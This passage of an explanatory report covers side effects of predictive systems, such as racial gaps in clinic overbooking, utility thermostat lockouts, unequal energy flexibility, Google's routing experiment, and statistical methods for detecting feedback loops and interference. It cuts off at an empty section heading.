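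Samorani and colleagues found that state-of-the-art scheduling methods would make Black patients in the data they studied wait about 30% longer than others. The software puts patients with a high predicted risk of missing their appointment into overbooked slots or the slots directly after them. Patients in the later slots may also have to wait, because the doctor may be running late.

According to Jercich, the gap remained when the researchers removed socioeconomic factors from the data. One likely reason is that other inputs carry much of the same information. For example, a patient's attendance record includes appointments missed because of unreliable transport, even if the software has no data on income.

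The researchers changed the software's objective to minimise the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, rather than that of all patients, along with the clinic's idle time and overtime. If one group's expected wait exceeds the other's, this "race-aware" version can reduce the waiting time it counts only by shortening that group's wait, until the two are equal. This eliminated the racial gap while keeping the combined measure of waiting time, idle time and overtime similar. Methods that did not explicitly consider race failed to achieve both fairness and efficiency.

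These results come from tests on simulated data and the clinic's records, not from a trial of the new schedules with patients. The 30% figure describes one clinic, although a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), presents it as a gap that Black patients can face at doctors' offices and other healthcare facilities. The gap elsewhere would depend on how much attendance differs between groups and how often the clinic overbooks.

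There is also an ethical disagreement. Jercich quotes the researchers' premise that it is "fundamentally unethical to punish black patients" for a lower predicted attendance rate, since they may face obstacles rooted in discrimination. A clinic could reply that more reliable patients shouldn't have to wait because others miss appointments. Equalising the groups in the example above does make group B wait. But the patients in group A who wait were just as reliable that day. They wait because other members of their group came less often, or because they themselves missed appointments in the past.

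A clinic can check its own records for such differences. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, an interview published by Virginia Commonwealth University, Harris explains that the method also works for other characteristics. For instance, if a clinic finds that women wait longer than men, it can balance their waiting times. Harris expects some patients to question the need for a change and others to take offence that the bias occurred at all.

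### Do long waits cause more missed appointments?

If patients who wait a long time are less likely to return, double-booking a group because of its forecast no-shows partly causes the no-shows. Suppose a group's no-show rate is 40% when nobody had to wait at the previous round of appointments, and rises by two percentage points for every 10% of attending patients who did. The clinic always double-books the group, so 30% of those who attend have to wait, and the no-show rate rises to 46%. Because fewer people then come, only 27% wait, and the rate falls to 45.4%. It settles at about 45%. The clinic's records then appear to justify double-booking more strongly, although double-booking caused five of the 45 percentage points.

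The evidence for this loop is weak. Samorani's *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, an earlier abstract of the same research, suggests that bad experiences may reduce patients' engagement and lead to more no-shows. *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times* mentions that long waits can discourage future attendance. Both papers present these claims as background and did not test them.

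Much more evidence exists about a different kind of waiting, the time between booking and the appointment. In *Predictors of No-Show in Neurology Clinics*, patients missed 8% of appointments booked up to a week ahead and 19% of those booked at least 60 days ahead. *Global Predictors of Appointment Non-Adherence in Primary Care Settings*, a systematic review, found the same association between longer waits and missed appointments in several studies. The association may not be causal, because patients with urgent problems tend to get early appointments and have a strong reason to come.

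An epilepsy clinic provides somewhat better evidence. *An innovative model of access and triage to reduce waiting* reports that the share of patients who missed their first appointment fell from 41% to 29% after the clinic changed how it offered appointments in order to shorten waits. But the study compared the clinic with its own past, so other changes could have contributed.

Double-booking lengthens the time patients spend in the waiting room but shortens their wait for an appointment. If the link between booking delays and no-shows is causal, overbooking could reduce no-shows overall, even if longer waits at the clinic drive some patients away. To separate these effects, a clinic could randomly choose which patients share a slot, keep booking delays the same for those who share and those who don't, and record whether each patient attends the next appointment.

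### Using the forecast to call patients

A clinic can also use a no-show forecast to help patients attend. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) summarises a review of trials in which a model selected patients for extra help. In three randomised trials, targeted phone calls reduced missed appointments by a median of 39%. Targeted text messages reduced them by 9% in one trial of 158,669 appointments. Three studies of overbooking gave very uncertain evidence of any effect.

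Phone calls can also narrow the racial gap in missed appointments. Flagel describes a randomised project in a US health system that serves many disadvantaged patients. Staff called patients whose predicted no-show risk was at least 15%, instead of using the predictions to put them into shared slots. The patients in the call group missed 33% of appointments, compared with 36% in the group that received standard care. Among Black patients, the rates were 36% with calls and 42% with standard care.

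Another US health system piloted outreach based on a commercial no-show model but rejected overbooking on equity grounds. The model's inputs included patients' ethnicity, religion and financial class.

The latest trial found no benefit from reminder calls. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, developed a model to predict missed MRI appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich. Patients it classified as likely no-shows received either a call or no reminder. The no-show rate was 21.9% among the 274 patients in the call group and 22.0% among the 460 in the control group.

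The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its margin of error is about six percentage points in either direction, and one of the earlier trials that Flagel lists found a reduction of 6.4 points. Staff also failed to reach 42% of the patients they called. Patients who answered missed 18.4% of their appointments, compared with 26.7% for those who didn't, but people who answer the phone may be more likely to attend anyway.

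The Zurich results also show how weak individual forecasts can be. Given a random missed appointment and a random attended one, the model ranked the missed one as the likelier no-show 65% of the time in tests on past data and 61% of the time in live use. Guessing would give 50%. The decline came partly from changes in the hospital's records. For example, appointments with no stated reason had been a strong warning sign, but they became much rarer.

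About 78% of the control patients came even though the model had classed them as high-risk. If the hospital had booked two such patients into each slot, both would have come about 61% of the time, assuming they attended independently. The hospital did not do this, but a clinic that did so with a similarly weak model would make many patients wait.

*Real-Time Analytics and AI for Managing No-Show Appointments in Primary Health Care* (AlSerkal, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger success at primary care clinics in the United Arab Emirates. Coordinators used a dashboard with a no-show model to contact patients at high risk of missing their appointments. The no-show rate fell from 20.8% in the three months before the launch to 10.3% in the three months after the launch month. Walk-in patients, who made up about 81% of visits, could use slots that became free.

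The study also reports that waiting times fell by 5.7 minutes, but this figure covers the whole visit. The wait for the nurse fell by 1.2 minutes and the wait for the doctor by 1.3. Most of the remaining reduction came between the start of the consultation and checkout.

The comparison was between July to September and November to January, with no control group, so the season could explain part of the change. Flagel notes that four of the eight researchers had ties to the vendor. The model's reported accuracy of 86% is only seven percentage points higher than that of a rule that predicts everyone will attend, which is right 79% of the time when the no-show rate is 21%.

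### How a utility controls a thermostat

A smart thermostat predicts when people will be at home, using motion sensors, phone locations or earlier changes to the setting. When it predicts an empty house, it reduces heating or cooling. If somebody works from home one weekday in five, but not on a fixed day, the house is 80% likely to be empty at noon on any weekday. The thermostat saves energy by treating it as empty every weekday, which leaves the resident uncomfortable on the day they work from home. As with double-booking, the burden falls on the person for whom the forecast is wrong.

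Utilities can connect many thermostats to manage electricity demand. The utility forecasts the next day's load, largely from the weather, and schedules an "event" for the hours when it expects a shortage. On a hot day, it raises the temperature setting in participating homes so their air conditioners run less. Residents can normally override the change. Volts' *Can distributed energy work around American utilities?* notes that utilities still coordinate very few of the thermostats, batteries and electric cars in American homes.

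The utility has to decide how far to raise the setting. Suppose each degree Celsius makes another 20% of households override it, and the reduction in load from each remaining household is proportional to the increase x. The total reduction is then proportional to

x(1 − 0.2x),

which is highest at 2.5 degrees, where half of the households override the event. At 2 degrees, the reduction is only 4% smaller, but 40% override it instead of 50%. A utility that considers only load would still choose 2.5 degrees, because it counts an override as lost capacity and not as a sign that somebody is too hot.

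Overrides are also an incomplete measure of discomfort. Some residents don't know how to reverse the setting, and others put up with the heat because they need the payment. If the utility blocks overrides, it loses even this information, and its records show that every household stayed at the new setting.

The same thermostat change can also affect homes very differently. Suppose a utility raises the setting by 3 degrees for three hours. A well-insulated home that warms by half a degree per hour ends up 1.5 degrees warmer, and its air conditioner stays off the whole time. A poorly insulated home that warms by 1.5 degrees per hour reaches the new limit after two hours and stays there. The second household is hotter and also saves less electricity, because its air conditioner starts again before the event ends.

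When an event ends, thermostats can cause a rebound peak, as chargers do at the start of a cheap period. Suppose 1,000 air conditioners each draw 3 kW and run half the time, so their combined load averages 1.5 MW. During a two-hour event they all switch off, and the homes warm by two degrees. If the utility then restores every setting at once, all the units run continuously and draw 3 MW, twice the normal load. If they cool the homes at one degree per hour, the peak lasts two hours and the extra electricity used equals the amount saved during the event.

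In reality, slightly less heat enters a home while it is warmer, so some of the saving remains. The utility can lower the peak by restoring the settings in groups, but the last group then stays hot for longer. It has to rotate the order between events so that the same households aren't always last.

### The Colorado lockout

On a Tuesday in August 2022, with temperatures above 90°F (32°C), the utility Xcel Energy prevented 22,000 customers in Colorado from changing their thermostats. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* and Fox Business' *Colorado utility company locks 22,000 thermostats in 90 degree weather* both report that Xcel confirmed the number, and Denver7 reports that the lockout lasted for hours.

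The customers had joined Xcel's AC Rewards programme, which paid them $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, told Denver7 that participants agreed to give up some control in return, and that the programme helped everybody by making the electricity system more reliable. He said this was the first time in six years that customers could not override the setting. Xcel attributed the emergency to an unexpected outage in Pueblo, along with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning.

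Tony Talarico, who was at his partner's home, said the thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). He had expected to override it as usual and had not known that he could be locked out. Other customers reported on social media that their homes were as hot as 88°F (31°C). These individual complaints are not a representative sample, but they suggest that a moderate thermostat setting does not guarantee a moderate temperature in every home.

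The programme's membership is less clear than the number of lockouts. Boston 25 News puts total membership at 22,000 and says that Xcel had 1.3 million electricity customers in the state. If both figures are right, the company locked out every member, and 1.7% of its customers gave up control for the benefit of all customers.

That could be a reasonable exchange, because a blackout would have left many people without any cooling, including those in the programme. To judge whether the lockout was necessary, an outside reviewer would need to know how close the system was to a blackout, how much load the thermostats removed, and how much of that reduction would have remained if people had been able to override the setting. If only 10% had overridden it, the utility could have kept about 90% of the reduction without locking anyone out.

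### Who can use electricity flexibly

Britain's electricity system also depends increasingly on households that can change when they use power. The system operator NESO runs a Demand Flexibility Service that pays people to shift their consumption when this helps the grid, and more than 1.4 million households and businesses have signed up. In *Stop wasting Britain's clean energy; let households and businesses help*, Beresford, NESO's director of markets, argues that flexibility makes better use of wind and solar power and reduces the investment in the electricity system that consumers pay for through their bills.

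Even households that don't take part can benefit. Ofgem's *Flexibility and Net Zero Survey Findings Report 2025* (2026), from the British energy regulator, explains that lower peak demand reduces the need for new power stations and networks, and so can lower costs for everybody. Whether it does depends on the size of the rewards. If flexibility saves the system S, participants receive R, and N households share the difference, each household's bill changes by

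−(S − R)/N.

Suppose 20 out of 100 households shift their consumption and save the system £3,000. If they share £2,000 in rewards equally, the remaining £1,000 takes £10 off every household's bill, so each participant gains £110 and each of the others gains £10. If the rewards total £4,000, the £1,000 shortfall adds £10 to every bill. Each participant still gains £190, but the other households each pay £10 more to help fund the rewards.

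In September 2026, the consumer organisation Which? published a collection of expert essays on who can take part in household energy flexibility. In the summary of *Household Energy Flexibility*, Edgar uses Ofgem's survey to estimate that the households with the most potential can shift about 10% of their electricity use on average. A quarter of UK households can shift only 0.1%.

For two households that each use 3,000 kWh a year, this is the difference between shifting 300 kWh and shifting 3 kWh. If each shifted kilowatt-hour saves 15 pence, the first household saves £45 a year and the second saves 45 pence. The real gap is probably larger, because households with electric cars tend to use more electricity.

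Michael Fell of University College London calls a household's ability to respond to price changes its "flexibility capital". It depends partly on equipment, such as a home battery or an electric car, which richer households are more likely to own. It also depends on daily routines, who lives there and how confident they are with digital technology. A parent who cooks for children at six o'clock can't easily wait until the price falls at ten.

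Households that use a lot of electricity cannot always change when they use it. Nesta, a British innovation charity, describes some households with prepayment meters that use a lot but have rigid schedules, and others that use little but have more freedom to choose when they use it. Edgar also describes households that use a lot of electricity and could shift some of it, but struggle to sign up to a flexible tariff, for instance because they have no working smart meter.

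Forecasts of average savings leave out differences between households. MCS Foundation's *Households could lose £375 annually* cites an estimate that flexibility could save an average household £375 a year by 2040, but warns that people with low incomes or limited digital skills are much less able to take part. *From Demand to System Co-Shaping* (Zhou, Kulcsár and Andrić, 2026) describes the same problem in transport planning, where combined demand figures hide differences in people's flexibility and access to technology.

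The British government wants 10 to 12 GW of flexible demand by 2030, up from 1.6 GW in 2024. Edgar points out that the latest update to its plan includes no metrics for which households take part or how taking part affects them. Britain could therefore meet the target while most of the rewards go to households that were already well off.

### Consent, overrides, payments and limits

Xcel's Colorado customers agreed once, when they enrolled. In the British scheme, people sign up and can then decide whether to join each event, Gallizzi writes in *Demand Flexibility Service explained*. There shouldn't be a penalty for joining and failing to reduce consumption, although suppliers' rules may differ.

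Asking people for consent each time protects them from surprises, but they have to pay attention. Ingrams explains in *There's a new way to get free electricity* that suppliers announce events by email or text message, often at quite short notice. People who rarely check their messages miss the reward. Automatic control is easier for them, provided they understand what they have agreed to. In either case, the person who signs up may not be the one at home when the event begins.

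Clinics could offer patients a similar choice, such as between a shared slot next week and a slot alone next month. The patients who share a slot would then have agreed to it and would get an earlier appointment in return. But someone who loses wages for every hour in a waiting room may be unable to accept the earlier slot, so a choice does not remove the inequality between people with flexible and inflexible schedules.

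Blocking overrides can also harm the operator. Zhou and colleagues report that drivers' willingness to let others manage their charging depends on compensation, trust and how much control they feel they have, whereas many optimisation studies assume that they will take part. Suppose 20% of households usually override a thermostat event. A lockout increases the load reduction from 80% to 100% of what is possible. If 10% of households then leave the programme, each later event without a lockout achieves 72% instead of 80%, and after three such events the utility has lost more than it gained. The lockout may still be worthwhile if it prevented a blackout.

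Flat payments don't reflect what people give up. Xcel paid the same $25 a year to a household that barely noticed an event and to one whose bedrooms overheated. A payment per event would at least increase with the number of interruptions. A payment per kilowatt-hour saved would go mainly to homes with large air conditioners, whose residents don't necessarily suffer the most.

An operator can also count the harm in its objective. Nokhiz and colleagues propose adding harms as a penalty, so that the system minimises

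f(x) + γE(x),

where f(x) is the original cost of a decision x, E(x) is the harm it causes to people the objective had left out, and γ is the weight of that harm. If E is a total, however, one home that is five degrees too hot counts the same as ten homes that are half a degree too hot. A large enough saving can also outweigh any harm.

A limit on the worst outcome avoids this. *Equitable Appointment Scheduling at a Healthcare Clinic* (2023) caps patients' expected waiting times and calculates the gaps between appointments needed to stay under that cap. The gaps depend on which treatments the clinic has already scheduled, because equal gaps control waiting times poorly.

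A thermostat programme could similarly stop controlling any home that becomes hotter than a set temperature, even during an emergency. This would protect residents who don't know how to override the setting, provided the sensor is in a room about as warm as the rest of the home. If 5% of homes reached the limit and all homes contributed equally, the utility would lose 5% of its load reduction. It could make this up by enrolling about 5% more homes, or by raising the setting slightly in homes that stay cool.

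## How to detect side effects in a running system

Operators usually check a predictive controller by comparing its forecasts with what happened, but this can miss a feedback loop completely. In the airline example, the forecast of high-fare sales was exactly right in the end, while revenue was a third lower than it could have been. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024), a standard alarm that goes off when a model's error rises did not detect the feedback loops in any of the simulations. The model's error fell in the simulations where its own predictions drove the loop.

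Rising forecast errors are hard to interpret. A railway's forecasts, for example, may become less accurate because people react to them or because the timetable has changed. To detect a side effect, an operator has to find out what would have happened under a different forecast or decision.

### Why past records may not be enough

Suppose a railway operator forecasts how many people will board the first carriage from the number of tickets sold, x, and always displays the forecast, ŷ = 0.4x. When it sells 200 tickets, it displays 80, and 80 people board. At least three explanations fit these records equally well, but they imply different outcomes if the operator displayed 60 instead.

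| Explanation | Formula for boarding | Boarding with a forecast of 80 | Boarding with a forecast of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast deters some passengers | 0.6x − 0.5ŷ | 80 | 90 |
| Passengers ignore the forecast | 0.4x | 80 | 80 |
| Passengers do exactly what the forecast says | ŷ | 80 | 60 |

Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because ticket sales and forecasts always move together.

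Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied when an operator can separate the two. The quantity they want to learn is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome Y for people with features x if the operator sets their forecast to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to a forecast that the model happened to make. The effect is "identifiable" if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer.

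The effect of a forecast on people's behaviour is not identifiable in general if the forecast is a fixed function of the features. Each combination of features always produces the same forecast, so nobody observes what the same people would have done under a different forecast.

An analyst who ignores people's response to the forecast can make large errors when the model changes. If the forecast deters passengers, as in the first explanation, an analyst who predicts boarding from ticket sales alone would still expect 80 passengers after the forecast falls from 80 to 60, but 90 would board. The error of 10 is the strength of the response, 0.5, times the change in the forecast, 20.

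### When records are enough

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three conditions under which records can reveal the effect, provided they include the forecasts people received.

**Random forecasts.** If forecasts contain some randomness, an analyst can compare similar people who received different forecasts. The records support conclusions about a new model only if the old system had some chance of issuing the new model's forecasts to the same people. Small random changes therefore let an operator learn about small updates, but not about a completely different model.

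Randomness in the decision also works if the forecast affects people only through that decision, as when a clinic draws lots for shared slots.

When a system acts only if a forecast reaches a cutoff, comparing cases just below and just above the cutoff can show the action's effect. For example, a display might show a red symbol when a carriage is forecast to be at least half full. Trains whose first carriage is forecast to be 49% or 51% full are almost alike, except that only the second group gets the symbol. If 70 people board the first carriage just below the cutoff and 62 just above it, the symbol probably deters about eight. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

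It requires everything else that affects boarding to change smoothly around the cutoff. The result also applies only to trains that are about half full, unless the symbol has the same effect on all trains.

**Forecasts more complex than the direct relationship.** Suppose ticket sales affect boarding in a straight line, but the forecast also contains a squared term:

Y = αx + βŷ, with ŷ = γx² + ξx.

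Substituting the forecast gives a coefficient of βγ on x². The operator knows γ because it built the model, so it can divide the coefficient by γ to get β, the effect of the forecast. Any curve in the boarding numbers must come from people's response to the display.

This is the weakest of the three conditions in practice. If boarding would follow a curve even without a display, anyone using the method will wrongly attribute that curve to the forecast and won't be able to detect the mistake from the same records.

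Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on US census income data, to which they added simulated effects of the forecast. When none of the conditions held, the analysis predicted worse with the old forecasts as an input than without them. When the forecasts included random noise, were more complex or were rounded, the analysis predicted outcomes under a new model about as well as if it had been trained on that model's own data. With 5,000 cases, its errors grew as the new model differed more from the old one. The researchers therefore recommend changing a model gradually.

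Detecting side effects requires knowing which forecasts people saw, so operators should store each forecast when somebody sees it, together with the features used to make it. An operator that keeps only features and outcomes may be unable to reconstruct the forecasts after several model updates.

### Adding noise to forecasts

An operator can create the missing variation. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) proposes adding a small random number to each forecast and measuring its effect on later forecasts. In principle an operator could learn the same by switching the system off for a while, but the paper notes that this is often impractical because other software depends on the predictions.

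The procedure is as follows:

1. The system calculates its forecast ŷ as usual.
2. It draws a random number ν with an average of zero, and publishes ŷ + ν.
3. In the next round, it calculates a new forecast.
4. The operator estimates how much the new forecast rises or falls with ν.

The random numbers have nothing to do with the weather, the season or the timetable. If the new forecasts still depend on them, the published forecasts must have affected the data. The estimated strength of the feedback is

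β = Cov(next forecast, ν) / Var(ν),

which is the slope of a straight line fitted through the points. The operator doesn't need to know how the feedback travels, so the method can uncover a loop that nobody suspected.

In the railway example, the operator can use the number of passengers who board in place of the next forecast. With n observations, noise of standard deviation σ and natural variation in boarding of standard deviation s, the standard error of the estimate is about

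s / (σ√n).

Suppose passengers respond with a strength of −0.5, as in the mild version of the earlier crowding example, and the standard deviation is 1 passenger for the noise and 10 for boarding. The effect equals two standard errors when 2 × 10/√n = 0.5, where n is the number of trains. This requires 1,600 trains, which takes 80 days with 20 suitable trains a day.

With 1,600 trains, chance error leaves the estimated effect below two standard errors in about half of trials. An operator that wants to be reasonably sure of finding the effect needs roughly 3,200 trains, enough for the estimate to exceed that threshold in four out of five trials.

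Larger noise shortens the test but makes the display less accurate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, 400 trains are enough to reach two standard errors. The operator can shorten the test as much without extra noise by first removing the variation in boarding that it can predict. If the day of the week and the original forecast explain three quarters of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is 5, and the test needs only 400 trains.

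Wager and colleagues extended the method to responses that are curved or jump at a threshold. They tested it on a search engine's classifier, which the company was about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. They used half of about 100,000 historical records to simulate feedback under about six invented rules. With a small amount of noise, the method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, including a jump. This shows that the method can work at a realistic scale, but the feedback was simulated rather than produced by real users.

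The noise averages zero, so a passenger who sees the display every day gets the right forecast on average. The method therefore detects quick reactions to individual forecasts but misses habits that form over months. It also measures only what the operator records. For example, a display might send passengers into a carriage where they block a wheelchair space, and the regression would not show this unless somebody counted such cases.

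### A test for feedback in a stream of cases

Many systems receive a continuous stream of cases, such as loan applications, and the mix of cases changes over time, which researchers call concept drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues distinguish "performative" drift, which a model's predictions cause, from "intrinsic" drift, which has other causes. Ordinary drift detectors register a change but cannot distinguish between the two kinds.

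The detector CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection replaces some of the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. For each case, it needs one numerical feature, the prediction made and, later, the correct answer. The operator chooses the length of a trial, the width of the bands that divide the feature, and a threshold for statistical significance.

Suppose a lender predicts whether applicants will repay. The detector divides applicants into income bands and predicts "will repay" for every second band, whatever the normal model predicts. It swaps the predictions after every 1,000 applicants, so that the bands it previously approved are now refused.

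If good borrowers who get a loan recommend the lender to similar people, good borrowers become more common among the approved applicants during each trial. The detector calculates how the shares of correctly and incorrectly predicted cases change between the first 100 cases of each trial and the last 100. It then uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another, and reports performative drift if the difference is significant. An economic upturn might also bring in more good borrowers, but it would be unlikely to switch bands every time the detector does.

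In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the detector became less reliable as the feedback weakened. When each prediction made similar cases less common, it detected a fairly strong effect in 100% of runs, an effect one tenth as large in 50%, and an effect one hundredth as large in 4%. It raised a false alarm in 10% of runs without any feedback, which is more often than it detected the weakest effect.

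Across all the experiments, false alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs without feedback. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they set the significance threshold at 1%. An operator should therefore repeat the test before acting on a single alarm.

The detector fails in several situations:

- If sudden outside changes happen more often than the predictions swap, it can't tell which change caused what.
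- If a group of cases slowly moves from one band to another during a trial, the detector can mistake this for feedback, or overlook feedback that is present.
- If one outcome is very rare, there are too few cases to compare. In a credit card dataset where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, the detector missed all the feedback the researchers had added.
- If the normal model makes many of the predictions and has already reached a stable point, the mix of cases no longer changes, so there is no drift to detect.

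The last failure matters most for systems that have been running for years. A model at a stable point may have a large influence on people even though its data change little. A detector that relies on change works best soon after launch, before the system settles.

ADWIN, a standard detector that monitors the incoming data instead of the errors, detected all but the weakest feedback from a model's own predictions. It performed better than the checkerboard in that test, but it also reacts to outside changes. An operator can use it as a first warning and then run an experiment to look for the cause.

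No one has yet tested the checkerboard in a live system. It also requires the operator to make some wrong predictions on purpose. This may be acceptable for film recommendations, but a lender would have to refuse some good applicants, and a clinic would have to treat some reliable patients as likely no-shows.

### Why randomising users fails on shared capacity

Companies often test new software by giving it to a random half of their users and comparing the two halves. This works if giving it to one user doesn't affect the others. But on a shared road, rerouting some drivers also affects the rest, which statisticians call interference. If the rerouting speeds up all drivers equally, the test shows no difference between the two halves.

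The comparison can even have the wrong sign. Suppose 2,000 drivers per hour use a motorway where a trip takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars per hour, so everyone needs 30 minutes. A ring road also takes 30 minutes, however many cars use it. An app tests a new algorithm on a random half of the drivers and sends 200 of them along the ring road. The motorway trip then takes 28 minutes. The test group averages 28.4 minutes and the other drivers 28, so the algorithm appears to lengthen trips, although it shortened the average trip in both groups.

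| | Before the test | During the test | If all drivers get the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers on the ring road | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Motorway trip | 30 minutes | 28 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average trip with the new algorithm | – | 28.4 minutes | 26.8 minutes |
| Average trip with the old algorithm | 30 minutes | 28 minutes | – |

The new algorithm would make trips 3.2 minutes shorter if everyone had it, but in the test it appears to make them 0.4 minutes longer. The untreated drivers look better because they get the faster motorway and none of them has to take the detour.

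Interference, where one person's forecast affects another person's outcome, also limits the methods described so far. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume it doesn't occur, and warn that if it does, changing a single forecast can have a different effect from introducing a new model for everybody. In the railway example, random noise shows how passengers react when one carriage appears fuller than the others. If the operator raised the forecast for every carriage by ten people, passengers would have little reason to move.

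One solution is to change the policy for a whole network at once. In a switchback experiment, the operator divides time into intervals, randomly assigns each interval to the new or the old policy, and compares the two sets. Everyone on the network experiences the same policy at any given time, so the comparison includes users' effects on one another.

*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) recommends this design for computer networks, where data connections share a cable as cars share a road. It suggests running a small test on individual users alongside a switchback that covers most of the traffic in one part of the network. Any difference between the two results indicates how much users affect one another. The paper describes a comparison before and after a launch as useful for building intuition but poor for testing new software, because anything else that changes at the same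 time distorts the result.

### Google's experiment in ten cities

Google used a switchback to test whether its navigation app could reduce congestion in ten large US cities. The full study is *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*, in *Nature Cities*, and the company's summary is *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). Google could observe the result on real roads, whereas in simulations such as *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024), researchers decide how many drivers follow an app's advice.

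In each city, the researchers chose about 100 regularly congested road segments. On treatment days, the app added a hidden penalty to routes through these segments, making it more likely to recommend alternatives with similar travel times and road types. On control days, it worked normally. The policy switched city-wide between days for six months, and the penalty changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of observed trips.

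The comparison uses the same road segments on both kinds of day. This avoids a common error in before-and-after studies, where researchers pick roads when congestion is unusually bad, and those roads then tend to improve anyway.

| Measure | Median change |
|---|---|
| Speed on targeted segments | About 2% higher |
| Fuel consumption rate on targeted segments | 0.5–1.0% lower |
| Speed on all affected segments | About 0.35% higher |
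| Speed on all affected segments in the morning and afternoon peaks | 0.5% higher |

The affected segments include the roads that received the diverted traffic, so their result is the better test of whether the app reduced congestion or only moved it. Arora and Kreidieh report that the effect on these segments was still positive but less certain. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central motorway to many roads on the edge of the city, each taking only a few more cars.

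The effect differed between cities. According to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), speeds on the targeted roads in Los Angeles rose by about 4.6%. In San Francisco, Google Maps sent some drivers from Highway 101 to Interstate 280, and those who stayed on 101 saved about 30 seconds or more.

The researchers estimated the effects with a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which each city's estimate depends partly on the results from the others. This reduces random error for cities with little data, but it also pulls unusual cities towards the average, so the ten estimates are not fully independent confirmations.

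Outsiders can check only part of Google's work. *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (RedState, 2026), a critical article on a conservative US website, reports that Google published its statistical code but keeps the trip and traffic data confidential. The journal did have the paper peer-reviewed.

### What carries over from one day to the next

A switchback relies on one day's policy not affecting the next day's results. Queues disappear overnight, so a one-day interval suits road traffic better than a one-hour interval. But a driver the app sends along Interstate 280 on Tuesday may choose it again on Wednesday, and the app may use Tuesday's speeds for later forecasts.

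A simple calculation shows the possible size of the error. Suppose the new policy raises speed by τ on the day itself, and a share c of this effect persists for one more day. If treatment and control days strictly alternate, every control day still has an increase of cτ from the day before. The experiment measures

τ − cτ = (1 − c)τ.

If the policy ran every day, its effect would be (1 + c)τ. If c is 0.25, the experiment would measure only 60% of that effect.

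An operator can reduce this problem by using longer intervals and ignoring the first day of each. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* notes that longer intervals leave fewer data points. Analysts usually treat each interval as a single data point, because everything within it may be connected. Over six months, day-long intervals give about 180 data points but week-long intervals give only 26, so a storm or a school holiday can more easily distort the comparison.

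Slow reactions are harder to detect. When a road becomes faster, it can attract people who previously travelled at another time or took the train. Transport researchers call this induced demand. If the new drivers arrive gradually over six months, they appear on treatment and control days alike, so their effect cancels out in the comparison. The experiment could keep showing a 2% improvement even if the additional traffic had made both kinds of day slower.

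Alexandre Bayen, who worked on the study, said the team kept the changes small to avoid attracting many more drivers, according to unwire.hk. The small changes make a large induced effect less likely in the experiment, but the results don't show what would happen if Google diverted far more traffic. To measure slow effects, researchers could keep the new policy in some cities for a year or more and compare them with cities that keep the old one.

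### Who was slowed, and who agreed

Google's summary states that the gains benefit all road users. The average driver can benefit even if some drivers do not. Infostart's *Kísérlet* (2026) reports that drivers who stayed on the original route became slightly faster, while those who took the detour needed slightly longer. According to unwire.hk, the alternative routes took about 30 seconds longer on average than the fastest ones.

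RedState gives the average saving as 0.25% of a trip, or three seconds on a 20-minute trip. If 2% of drivers are diverted and lose 30 seconds each, the loss averages 0.6 seconds across all drivers. The average saving would then be larger than the average loss, but each diverted driver would lose ten times as much as the average driver gains.

The losses may also fall repeatedly on the same people. A commuter who passes a targeted segment every weekday could receive the slower route on about 65 mornings in six months and lose roughly half an hour in total. Averages over trips do not show this, so Google would have to follow the same drivers over time and report how much the most affected ones lost.

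Speeds on road segments are also not enough to tell whether drivers save time. If a 20-kilometre trip at 60 km/h becomes a 23-kilometre trip at 66 km/h, the driver goes faster but arrives almost a minute later. Travel time for complete trips is a better measure, but press reports are inconsistent about what the reported reduction covers. RedState gives a reduction of 0.69% for trips across all affected roads, while Infostart gives 0.7% for the congested segments.

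The drawbacks are different for people who live beside the alternative routes. Google's summary reports speeds, fuel use and emissions, but not noise or accidents. The preference for similar types of road should have kept much of the traffic off residential streets.

Drivers apparently did not know about the experiment. RedState writes that nobody told them which kind of day it was, but iPhoned's *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien* says it is unclear whether drivers received any information. It adds that Google would not tell the news site SFGATE whether local authorities knew.

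In *Google'i eksperiment kasvatas suurlinnades liikluskiirust paar protsenti*, the Estonian technology commentator Port asks how much freedom people are willing to give up for a common benefit. He points out that the sacrifice would be pointless if the faster roads attracted new traffic that slowed them down again.

Even if each of Google's detours was tiny, drivers could use their freedom to choose another route only if they knew that the app's first suggestion might not be the fastest. A company could announce an experiment in advance, let users opt out of detours, and keep the treatment days secret so that people don't change their behaviour. It could not offer the same choice to other drivers or to residents, because the policy changes traffic for everyone, so a city authority would have to decide for them.

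A California bill, AB 2015, would require the state's transport agency to study how navigation apps affect motorways and local roads, and to report by January 2028. In September 2026, unwire.hk reported that the legislature had passed the bill and that it was awaiting the governor's decision.

### Measurement by outsiders

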